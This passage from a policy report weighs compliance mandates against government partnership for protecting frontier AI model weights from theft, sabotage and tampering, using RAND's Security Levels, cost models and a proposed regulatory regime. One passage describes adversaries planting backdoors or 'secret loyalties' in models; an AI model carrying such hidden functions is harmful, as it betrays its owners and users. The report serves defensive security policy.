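# Partnership or Compliance: How Governments Can Manage AI Security Risk

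## What are the two models, and what risk are they meant to manage?

AI security is the protection of AI systems, and of what companies need to build and run them, from theft, sabotage, tampering and unauthorised use. Private companies build most of the world's most capable AI systems, and foreign intelligence services are among those who would like to steal or damage them. A government that wants these systems protected therefore has to work through firms it does not own. Under compliance delegation, the government sets security requirements and leaves firms to meet them with their own knowledge and money. Under partnership, it contributes its own intelligence, money, facilities and people, and shares the decisions with the firms. Judging between the two models requires some knowledge of what an attacker could steal or damage and who would be harmed.

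### Model weights and the harm to outsiders

A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and the companies that build them are frontier developers. During training, a computer adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model does its task well. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, explained why a thief would want a model's weights more than anything else its developer owns. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of that period. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who has the weights avoids almost all of the training cost. Weights have become more valuable since then, and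 *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the product of billions of dollars of research and development. By mid-2024, RAND knew of one leak, or two on a looser count, that had permanently put a leading model beyond its developer's control. That count was based on press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

When a model is stolen, the company loses its investment, but other people may lose more. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can refuse a request, watch for abuse and close an account. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk, that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. How much this matters depends on what the model can do, and developers have begun to worry. *Governance Approaches to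 Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out that its newest model might help someone develop biological weapons.

Tampering does a different kind of damage, because the rightful owner keeps using the altered system. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a backdoor (a hidden function that only the attacker can trigger) and saves it for a war. The company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. *AI Integrity* (2026) uses the term "secret loyalties" for hidden changes that make a model serve someone other than its owner and users, and treats protection against them as a goal as important as secrecy. Mitch and colleagues add that if an army or an intelligence agency relies on the model, tampering could make it give misleading answers about military operations or Top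 Secret material.

Sabotage may become a bigger worry than theft. Thiergart argued that when two countries have models of similar quality, each has little to gain from stealing the other's but much to gain from slowing the other down, especially once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. She did not claim to know whether a developer would need days or months to recover from such an attack. Nuclear power and electricity have a record of accidents and blackouts, but Mitch and colleagues concede that AI offers little precedent for a private security lapse that did serious damage to society. The case for public harm is plausible, and the stakes could be very high, but nobody can yet quantify the risk.

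The main case for sharing the work of security starts from externalities, the economic term for costs that fall on people other than the decision-maker.

### Two meanings of "AI security"

Gekker and colleagues observe that some people use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from cyber threats, while others use it to mean the implications of advanced AI for national security. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) shows how easily the two meanings can be confused. It opens by describing China's progress as a great unknown "in AI security". It then reports that in June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the world was only months away from AI models that would dramatically speed up cyber threats.

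That warning is about attacks made with AI. Hospitals, banks, power companies and everyone else who runs vulnerable software need to defend against them, whether or not anybody ever steals a model. The main subject here is protecting AI systems, a much narrower job that centres on a handful of companies and their data centres, suppliers and staff. The two jobs overlap when someone steals a model that is good at hacking, since it can then be used to attack everyone else. The distinction also matters when reading the literature, because Gekker and colleagues use a definition that covers both, and their ten most important priorities include research on making AI write safer code as well as hardware to guard weights.

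### The five Security Levels

The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, listed 38 methods of stealing weights, and asked the experts how feasible each method was for attackers with different resources. It used their answers to create five Security Levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Gekker and colleagues later estimated how long developers would need to reach the top three.

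| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Estimated time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | No estimate |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | No estimate |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist and industrial-espionage groups, disgruntled employees | About one year |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Two to three years |
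| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least five years, with state help |

SL5 is meant to withstand a much larger kind of state operation than SL4. According to *AI Integrity*, the smaller kind takes about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, while the larger can take 1,000 people, several years and close to $1 billion. RAND words its claims more cautiously as the attackers get stronger. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

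RAND also attached a benchmark to each level, which lists the minimum measures a system at that level would need. The SL3 benchmark calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. At SL5, the developer stores all weights except those in production use on a network with no connection to the outside world, and allows nobody near the hardware unsupervised. RAND offered the benchmarks as information for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. That caution is warranted because the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A government that writes "SL5" into a rule therefore specifies the attacker a system must withstand,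 but experts still disagree about whether any particular list of measures would stop that attacker.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* likewise states that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. Thiergart guessed in May 2025, based on her contacts with AI developers, that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well behind.

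Gekker and colleagues base their time estimates on expert judgement, not on a schedule of works. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and might, as their disclosure acknowledges, profit if governments and developers took up the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for that reason. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, is more optimistic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, its first draft standard (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims for 2028 or 2029, whereas five years from 2026 would be 2031. The dates differ partly because the Task Force wants developers to be *able* to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is a lower bar than having it in operation.

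Both groups estimate that developers can pay for SL3 and SL4 themselves, but that SL5 will probably need help from the state. SL5 requires special buildings and new security features in AI chips, which take years to produce, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will then have to wait several more years for SL5.

### Four questions that define the models

The two models differ in who sets the goal, who knows the threat, who pays, and who is accountable for failure. These distinctions also help describe the many mixtures of the two.

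Under compliance delegation, the government sets the aim in a law, a licence or a contract. The company has to work out who might attack it and how, using its own staff, its suppliers and any guidance the authorities publish. It also pays for the defences. If they fail, a regulator can fine the company, withdraw a permission or publicise the lapse.

In a partnership, government and company agree on which attacker they want to stop and by what date. They pool their knowledge, and the state can contribute a lot. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, notes that the national security community has experience with state attackers whose methods may be unfamiliar to many people in industry. The two parties share the cost through direct funding, tax relief or a government promise to buy from developers that reach a certain level. The weakness of this model is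 that each party can blame the other for a failure. Gekker and colleagues therefore want the agreement to settle who decides on standards, money and daily operations, and they suggest independent audits, perhaps under a joint board.

Both models lie between two simpler arrangements, self-regulation and state ownership.

| | Self-regulation | Compliance delegation | Partnership | State ownership |
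|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim? | The company | Government | Both, by agreement | Government |
| Who knows the threat? | The company, as far as it can see | The company, with published guidance | Both, by pooling what they know | Government agencies |
| Who pays? | The company | The company | Both | Taxpayers |
| Who answers for failure? | The company, to customers and investors | The company, to a regulator | Both, as their agreement divides it | Government |

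Google DeepMind's safety framework is an example of self-regulation. The company picks a Security Level for each dangerous ability that its models might acquire. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows how much freedom that leaves. DeepMind adopts RAND's goals but explicitly not its benchmarks. For models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, it chose a level "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", reasoning that the people such a model would help most are not skilled enough at theft to require stronger security. Nevo objects that SL2 does not protect against crime syndicates or insiders. For models that could automate AI research, DeepMind recommends SL4 but adds that the whole field must adopt it, which no single company can bring about by setting its own rules.

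Nevo's proposal is near the other end. The US government would own SL5 data centres, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars. Full state ownership would go further and include the models and the developer.

The table sorts the options by how much the state itself contributes. Mitch and colleagues instead sort them by how firmly they bind the company, with government-enforced standards at one end, voluntary collaboration and self-regulation grouped at the other, and co-regulation (industry drafts the standards, a public authority approves and enforces them) somewhere in the middle. These two measures can vary separately, since a partnership can be a loose exchange of advice or a contract with penalties, and a government can bind a company tightly while giving it nothing.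 Much of the disagreement over whether partnership is a "soft" option probably comes from confusing the two.

"Compliance delegation" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Writers on AI policy more often speak of compliance regimes or mandatory standards, which leave open who supplies the knowledge and the money. "Public-private partnership" is well established, but its meaning ranges from a long joint contract in which a government and a firm share costs and risks, often for more than twenty years, to almost any cooperation between them. Gekker and colleagues even include "regulatory partnerships", in which the state mandates security investments, and a definition that broad also covers compliance delegation. Partnership here means that both sides contribute resources and share decisions, with or without a long contract.

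### One case under both models

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer has access to the weights of its best model. A foreign intelligence service learns he is in debt, pays it off and asks for a copy. RAND lists bribery and extortion of staff among the methods of attack, and its experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, but this one is backed by a state with the tools and patience that SL4 and SL5 are meant to address. In a real case of employee theft, cited by Gekker and colleagues, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

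Under compliance delegation, the law might require background checks, tight limits on access and prompt reports of any breach. The company orders a commercial check, which typically covers criminal records and past employment, and the engineer passes. Gekker and colleagues note that such a check will not detect money troubles that expose someone to blackmail, or contact with foreign intelligence officers. The company also isn't told that the intelligence service is recruiting in its industry.

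The company still has technical barriers, which can be good. It can require two people to approve any sensitive operation and let staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. It can also cap the rate at which data leaves the machines. Weight files are large, so at one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to get out, long enough for someone to notice. These barriers work against any insider, whoever is paying him, and the company can build them without state secrets. They do make work less convenient, and RAND's experts disagreed strongly over whether such caps work at all and how few people should have access.

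If a foreign service gets a copy of the model anyway, the regulator checks whether the company met the requirements and penalizes it if it fell short. A company that met them all has done its duty, even though the foreign service now has the model.

A partnership keeps the technical barriers and adds other defences around them. A counterintelligence agency may already be watching the officer who approached the engineer, and can warn the company. The state can help vet staff more deeply than an employer could. Its specialists can also simulate insider attacks. Nevo proposes that government teams attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes with an insider's credentials. After a theft, the agency can pursue the foreign service, which no company can do. But if the agency knew about the officer and kept quiet to protect a source, it shares the blame, and its agreement with the company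 needs to cover that possibility in advance.

The advantage depends on the agency knowing something and being willing to share it with someone cleared to hear it. Thiergart considers the American system of security clearances too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues therefore sets up five tiers of private vetting, which they think is as close to government clearance as a company can get. They list as an open question whether this is enough against an SL5 attacker. A well-written rule might deal with the engineer if private vetting is enough, but otherwise the company needs the state's help, however strict the rule.

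Both models are less effective at protecting what the engineer knows. The cap may stop him from taking out two terabytes, but he can still explain how his employer trained its AI model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can convey some of that know-how.

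## Why should governments share the work of securing AI?

Gekker and colleagues make the fullest argument for partnership, which rests on four premises. Companies spend too little on security because much of the harm from a breach falls on other people. Some defences need legal powers and knowledge that only states have. Protection at SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, takes years of work that no company will fund alone. And only governments can negotiate with other governments. Each premise, if true, is a reason for governments to act, but they could act by writing rules and leaving companies to meet them. The case for partnership therefore depends on which premises favour sharing the work.

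Three authors work for Irregular, the security-testing company, and two of them founded it and hold shares. They disclose that some of the recommendations, including public-private partnerships, could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the paper. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, but that interest is relevant to a different chapter.

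RAND's independent reviewers had no financial stake in the outcome and saw the disclosure before they started. RAND asked them whether the method could favour authors with conflicts of interest and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot show which priorities a group without commercial interests would have picked. The invited experts chose and ranked the priorities, and individual authors then wrote the reasoning for each. The case for partnership is therefore an argument by a few specialists rather than a survey result.

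It also relies on RAND's 2024 study of model weights, which shares two authors with the new paper, one of them a founder of Irregular. Anthropic quotes the same study to explain why SL5 is out of its reach. The three documents agree about SL5 largely because they rely on the same judgement.

### Companies bear only part of the harm

The argument that companies underinvest in security is older than frontier AI. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a report to the US Department of Homeland Security, separates the costs of a breach into two kinds. The company bears the costs of repairs, lost customers and legal claims. Other costs are externalities, such as the sales a business partner loses when malware spreads to its systems. A company that counts only its own costs will spend too little on security.

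The executives Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave externalities little or no weight when setting security budgets. The researchers also studied four companies that had suffered major breaches: Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. Such breaches often hurt a company's earnings that year, but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as its share price. Companies also tended to wait for a serious breach and then raise spending sharply. Waiting may be tolerable for a shop, which can reissue cards, but it is a poor approach for an AI developer because nobody can recall a stolen model.

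Gekker and colleagues apply the argument to AI, saying that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while benefits such as lower national-security risk go to society at large. Larry Clinton, president of an industry body called the Internet Security Alliance, also argues that a large share of the benefit of a company's security goes to others. His members would presumably welcome the government measures he proposes, which are tax incentives, cost sharing and safe harbours (legal protection for companies that follow an agreed standard).

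The obvious objection is that rich companies already have good reason to guard their property. As Mitch and colleagues present it, frontier developers have valuable secrets, reputations to protect, and the money and skill to do it, and several have published security commitments without any law requiring them to. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, reports a similar view among supporters of light regulation, who say the companies themselves want to avoid Chinese domination and technical catastrophe. This objection is stronger for AI than for most industries, because hackers who steal a developer's weights take something that cost the developer billions, whereas the immediate victims when a shop's card numbers are stolen are its customers.

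Mitch and colleagues reply that the developers are in a race. Security slows them down, and a company has reason to skimp on it if it expects its rivals to do the same. They cite former employees who described a lax attitude to safety and security at leading developers. Arnold points to a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. If that was right, companies with strong motives to protect themselves were still vulnerable to cheap attacks.

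The developers' own policies are better evidence. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, because one developer's precautions are worth much less to society if the others do not match them. The 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the safety and security of frontier models as "a global public good". Anthropic has gone further and changed its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's earlier policy was to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations include security at roughly SL4 for models that could help well-resourced teams develop new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. Anthropic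 says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally, but it has promised to follow them where it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic can probably afford SL4 but will not promise it unless its competitors adopt it too, which is roughly what the underinvestment argument predicts. However, it is also convenient for a company to believe that every company must act, so Anthropic's statements are not conclusive.

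Any remedy has to cover every frontier developer, because a spy who finds one too difficult to rob may rob another with a model nearly as good. In that case, a subsidy to a single company would mostly move the theft elsewhere. A law can cover every developer more easily than a series of voluntary agreements can, and Anthropic itself thinks the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers.

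### How large is the gap? An illustration

A simple model of security spending that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 helps show what the argument for sharing this work does and does not support. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) restates the model, in which a company faces a probability of attack, a probability that an attack succeeds, and a loss if it does. Spending on security lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. The company should keep spending until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb used to relate spending to the chance of a successful attack, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss.

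The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real developer. Assume that an attack is certain to come. If the company spends *z* million dollars, the attack succeeds with probability

*v* / (*az* + 1)

where *v* is the chance of success with no extra spending and *a* measures how much protection each million buys. If a breach costs *L* million dollars, the total cost is the spending plus the expected loss, *z* + *vL* / (*az* + 1). That total is lowest when

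*z* = (√(*vaL*) − 1) / *a*

If *v* is 0.4, *a* is 0.01, and the company would lose $1 billion in a breach, the square root is 2. The company therefore spends $100 million, which cuts the risk of a breach from 40% to 20%. If the loss to everyone, including the company, is $25 billion, the square root is 10, the best budget is $900 million, and the risk falls to 4%.

Stopping at $100 million makes financial sense for the company. Spending another $800 million would cut its risk by 16 percentage points, which is worth $160 million to the company and $4 billion to society.

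The objection about rich companies can be put in the same terms. If the company had $10 billion of its own at stake, it would spend about $530 million and reduce the risk to 6.3%, which closes much of the gap. The result depends on how the private loss compares with the total loss, and nobody has a good measurement of the total. We should expect developers to do most of the job unprompted if a stolen model mainly hurts its owner, but not if the main dangers are biological weapons or wartime sabotage.

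Externalities do not justify unlimited spending either. Gordon, Loeb and others added them to the model in 2015. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises their finding that the best budget rises by at most 37% of the expected loss to outsiders. Here that limit is about $3.5 billion, and the actual increase is $800 million.

The original model probably understates the threat from state attackers because it treats an attack as a fixed hazard. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and rewards. With that change, the original formula recommends too little spending for a wide range of starting conditions, and a defender may rationally spend as much as the whole potential loss. Callegaro and colleagues model attacks that arrive in bursts, and find that a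 budget that responds to them does considerably better than a fixed one. Both results suggest that the $900 million figure is rough and probably low.

A government could close the gap by requiring the company to spend $900 million or by subsidizing the spending. In this example, the last dollar of the $900 million saves the company only four cents, so the state would have to pay 96% of the bill before the company chose that budget voluntarily. The externality alone therefore justifies a mandate at least as well as a subsidy, and a mandate costs taxpayers much less. But executives in the survey by Gordon and colleagues named cost sharing, grants and tax incentives as the measures most likely to make them spend more, and those interviewed strongly resisted further federal regulation.

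A mandate has to require the right security measures. Gordon and colleagues show that if a company's security budget is fixed and already well spent, a rule that redirects the money makes the company less secure. If the company spends its budget badly, the rule helps only if the government has correctly identified what is wrong. Rules are more promising where the budget can grow, as it presumably can at a frontier developer. Even then, someone has to know which defences would stop a foreign intelligence service.

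### Powers and knowledge that only states have

Gekker and colleagues say that developers need the state's help to reach SL5 because it requires isolated facilities at secure sites and counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators. A government can designate and run sites with classified protections, and its offensive hackers can test a developer's defences with methods that private specialists would struggle to reproduce.

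In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) list similar strengths: governments know how to protect data, seal off facilities and vet people. They add that governments can run complex counterintelligence investigations across several countries, at least "on their good days". Data centres are easy for an enemy to find, and their owners will look to governments to defend them actively.

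Even very capable companies have asked for this kind of help. A Hoover Institution account describes how, after malware corrupted its system, Google turned to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and agreed to share what it knew about the malicious code. Nobody doubted Google's technical skill, and the author found it remarkable that the company had approached the government at all. More recently, AI companies have called on President Trump to confront industrial espionage by states and to make it easier for them to deal with the security agencies, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

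A sceptic could answer that developers can acquire the skills themselves by hiring former intelligence officers and using AI. Anthropic (2026) plans to develop largely automated attacks on its own systems that would outdo the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. It also wants to use AI to search its development records for suspicious behaviour by insiders. If such projects work, the state's lead in technical know-how may shrink. The most useful intelligence may also be the hardest to share because, as CSET acknowledges, it can reveal a secret source or method.

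CSET replies that agencies can still share what they have learned from running secure facilities without revealing their sources. Legal powers are a more convincing reason for governments to share the work than know-how. A company can hire a former counterintelligence officer, but that person no longer has the authority to tap a foreign intelligence officer's phone or arrest anyone. Government vetting also has a legal force that an employer's questionnaire lacks. Gekker and colleagues note that lying to government vetting officers can carry legal penalties.

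A government can use some of these powers, such as chasing spies and publishing guidance, without sharing decisions with developers. But other work has to be done jointly. The government needs access to a company's systems to test its defences, and it needs to know who works there to warn the company about a particular recruit. The company must also be able to act on what it learns.

To see what such help might be worth, suppose in the earlier illustration that the state's help makes each dollar of security spending four times as effective, raising *a* from 0.01 to 0.04. The last column adds the company's spending to the expected share of the $25 billion loss and excludes the state's costs of providing the help.

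| Situation | Company spends | Risk of breach | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state help, company chooses its budget | $100 million | 20% | $5.1 billion |
| State help, company chooses its budget | $75 million | 10% | $2.6 billion |
| No state help, best budget for society | $900 million | 4% | $1.9 billion |
| State help, best budget for society | $475 million | 2% | $1.0 billion |

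With both state help and the right budget, the risk falls from 4% to 2% and the company's bill falls by almost half. Society is about $925 million better off than under the best mandate alone. Sharing the work is worthwhile if the help costs the state less than that. Otherwise, the government should rely on a mandate.

Help without an obligation does worse than a mandate without help. A company that gets more protection for each dollar cuts its budget to $75 million and stops at a 10% risk. Help alone would have to make each dollar 25 times as effective to bring the risk down to 4%. This is consistent with the survey by Gordon and colleagues, in which executives said that technical assistance, information sharing and faster security clearances did little to make them spend more. Help can still be useful, and executives in the interviews thought information sharing was potentially very valuable.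 But a partnership also needs some way to set the budget, through a rule, a contract or public money.

The case for partnership over a plain mandate therefore depends on how much the state's special capabilities improve a developer's defences. The fourfold improvement is an assumption, and nobody has published a measurement for a frontier developer.

### Years of work before any return

Reaching SL5 would take at least five years with state help, and CSET says that even developing the option to protect some weights against state attackers could take years. This is difficult partly because a developer has to guard the weights while many untrusted people use the model.

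According to Gordon and colleagues, companies have two reasons to avoid this kind of research. The returns are very uncertain, so managers discount them heavily, and much of the benefit of a success goes to firms that paid nothing. A developer that financed a new security feature for AI chips might also protect its competitors.

SL5 also violates the Gordon-Loeb model's assumption that the first dollar spent does the most good, because half of an isolated data centre may protect almost nothing. Suppose that a complete SL5 system would cut the risk from 20% to 2%. With the losses used above, it would be worth $180 million to the company and $4.5 billion to society. If it cost $1 billion, the company would build none of it, even though the benefit to society would be several times the cost.

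By the same arithmetic, a finance ministry should be cautious about paying for SL5. Nevo estimated that state-owned SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. A $20 billion programme that achieved this reduction would pay for itself only if a breach did more than about $110 billion of damage. Some of the money would presumably buy computing power that developers need anyway, which lowers that threshold, but state funding would still be justified only if a breach would do very large harm.

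Companies already put vast sums into data centres, which bring in revenue, but extra isolation mostly makes a data centre less convenient to use. Anthropic also promises in its policy to do "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but research is much cheaper than construction. When Anthropic announced the third version of its policy in February 2026, it said it had put its current safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might prove impossible without collective action.

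Governments also struggle to keep to five-year plans. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that elections and changing budgets could interrupt the work, and recommend multi-year funding with support from both main US parties. Zelikow and colleagues similarly want longer contracts that depend less on annual budget votes.

Long timelines are mainly a reason for public funding. A government could fund much of the research through ordinary grants, or promise to buy from the first developer that reaches SL5, without sharing control. Partnership becomes more attractive once the research has to be turned into buildings and hardware that suit a particular developer's work. Gekker and colleagues warn that older partnerships may be a poor guide because the government was usually the main developer of the technology and could build security in from the start, whereas a few private companies control frontier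 AI.

### Dealing with other states

Companies cannot sign treaties, and Gekker and colleagues expect any lasting international arrangement on AI security, whether on standards, verification or incident response, to need talks between governments. Deterrence is also a job for governments. The United States has not said what it would do if another country stole a model's weights or sabotaged a data centre, so an attacker may reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable. American agencies can usually work out who was behind a major cyber operation, although they find it harder to prove this in public.

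Diplomacy could make security cheaper. Under Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, developers would prepare for the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would no longer have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. In the Gordon-Loeb model, this lowers the probability of an attack, which the illustration set at 100%. Halving that probability halves the expected loss before any spending on defences.

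All this may be true, but it does little to support partnership, and less than any of the other three premises. Governments negotiate about many industries that they only regulate. Their negotiators need to know what an inspector could verify inside a data centre, and developers are the best people to ask, but governments could get much of that information through a reporting law.

Zelikow and colleagues point out that the leading AI developers recruit from all over the world, and that enough of their staff must believe the work makes many countries safer, not just one. This makes the choice of partners harder, and they therefore want a coalition of governments from the beginning. A partnership designed around one country's advantage could drive away some of the researchers whose knowledge it was supposed to protect.

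## How does a compliance regime work, and where is it strong or weak?

A mandate can make a developer spend more on security than it would choose to, but someone has to write the requirements, check that companies meet them and penalise those that don't. Mitch and colleagues studied how American agencies and industry bodies do this in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and defence contracting. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at an AI developer at the time, and then sketched three illustrative regimes for AI. They could not say which kind of regime produces the best security, because there is too little public data on how well companies under regulation resist attacks. Their designs therefore draw mostly on what seems to make companies comply.

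### The four parts of a regime

Every regime in the study had four elements, and regimes worked less well when any of them was weak.

The overseer needs legal authority, technical knowledge and enough staff. It can be a government agency, an industry consortium or a mixture of the two. Requirements set out what a company must protect and how well. Verification checks whether the company has done so, through inspections, audits of documents, automated scans, incident reports or attestation (the company's own signed statement). Enforcement penalises neglect with fines, bad publicity, or the loss of a licence or contract.

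Attestation is cheap but unreliable. In two of the American regimes, later audits found that many companies lacked basic safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors test AI developers' practices against standards and check whether the developers' claims about safety and security are true. Both require secure access to information that developers do not publish.

Regulators seem to use penalties sparingly. They usually give a company a deadline to fix the problem and save punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

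### One rule written three ways

A regulator that wants to limit access to model weights can write a prescriptive, outcome-based or risk-informed rule. A prescriptive rule specifies the measures, an outcome-based rule specifies the result, and a risk-informed rule ties the measures to the danger. The outcome-based rule below paraphrases an example from Mitch and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

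| Type | The rule | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | At most 50 named employees may log in to the servers that hold the weights. Each uses a hardware security key, and two must approve any copy. | The list of names, the login settings and the approval records |
| Outcome-based | The company must prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights. | The company's security plan and the results of test attacks |
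| Risk-informed | Each year the company assesses who might want the weights and what harm a thief could do, and restricts access to match. | Whether the assessment is credible and the restrictions fit it |

The prescriptive rule is the easiest to understand and enforce, but it covers only what its drafters thought of. Experts told RAND that some staff, for example in legal departments, may have "break glass" access to sensitive material, such as all the relevant encryption keys. Companies keep this access for emergencies, administration or compliance. A company could obey the 50-person rule while a lawyer who is not on the list holds keys that decrypt the weights.

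The outcome-based rule covers the lawyer's keys, because it covers every way of stealing the weights. However, nobody can observe in advance that a state's attempt to steal them will fail, and a spy who succeeds may leave no trace. So the inspector has to judge a plan, and two inspectors may disagree. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a developer that promised to make theft of its weights "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states. The reviewers gave it zero on one criterion because the promise was not quantitative.

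Gekker and colleagues also want standards to include figures, such as how quickly a company detects an intruder, instead of a requirement to "adequately protect" its weights. For instance, a regulator could require a company to stop a government team with a stolen employee login from copying the weights within four weeks, and to notice the attempt within a day. The company could still choose its defences, and the inspector would have something to measure.

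The risk-informed rule avoids wasting money on protecting models that nobody would steal. Its weakness is that the company assesses its own risk and saves money if it finds little, so an outsider has to review the assessment. Many real regimes combine all these approaches, as does the mandatory regime that Mitch and colleagues propose for AI.

### How a developer would go through SAFE-AI

"Partnership or Compliance" calls its compliance regime SAFE-AI, short for Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI. Congress would create it by law and turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, into a regulator called the AI Safety and Security Institute. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions.

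Imagine a company that has used 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) to train a model. It registers the model through a secure portal and reports its type, the estimated number of operations and the source of the computing power. The regime uses training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do, and assigns the company to a tier. The board would set the thresholds, for which Mitch and colleagues give these examples:

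| Tier | Training compute | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10²⁶ FLOPs | A security plan that meets baseline rules and outcome standards against state attackers; regular audits, government test attacks and continuous reporting |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOPs | A security plan that meets the baseline rules; yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Less than 10²³ FLOPs | Registration, the baseline rules and self-certification |

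The company is in Tier 1, so it looks for weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, then writes a security plan. The prescriptive baseline could correspond roughly to SL3, and the outcome standards to SL3 and SL4, so even the top tier would stop short of SL5.

The institute reviews the plan and approves it once satisfied. Its inspectors then compare the plan with what the company does. They visit sites, interview security staff, developers and executives, and walk through the company's procedures for training models and responding to incidents.

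From then on, the company must report any significant security incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It also scans its networks regularly and reports quarterly on smaller incidents and how fast it detects and handles them. Red teams (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission) from the NSA or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) test its defences. Employees can report violations confidentially, and the law forbids retaliation against them. SAFE-AI is not pure compliance delegation, because the government red teams contribute some of the state's own skill.

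Now suppose an inspector discovers that engineers have been copying weights without a second person's approval. The institute issues a corrective action plan with a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical failure or 90 for a moderate one, and checks progress every month. If the company fixes the problem in time, it pays nothing. If not, it faces penalties on this scale:

| Violation | Examples | Fine |
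|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documents, late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 per infraction |
| Significant | Repeated failure to implement core controls | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failure, wilful negligence, compromised sensitive systems | At least $10 million, plus for instance $5 million a day until the company fixes the problem |

The institute could also halt training or deployment after severe or repeated violations, and name the company in an annual blacklist. Mitch and colleagues would cap a company's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, such as 2%, to avoid overburdening smaller developers.

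That cap could make the fines too weak. In the earlier illustration of security spending, the best budget for society was $900 million, while the company preferred $100 million. The larger budget would leave the company $640 million worse off, after counting its own expected losses. Fines for a critical violation would reach that amount after 126 days, but a 2% cap allows a fine that large only if the company's annual revenue is at least $32 billion. If fines were the only sanction, a developer with less revenue would save money by paying them. A start-up funded by investors, with revenue of $50 million, could be fined at most $1 million, however dangerous its model. The power to halt training would probably matter more to a frontier developer than the fines, although a government worried about falling behind other countries may hesitate to use it.

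### Two voluntary schemes

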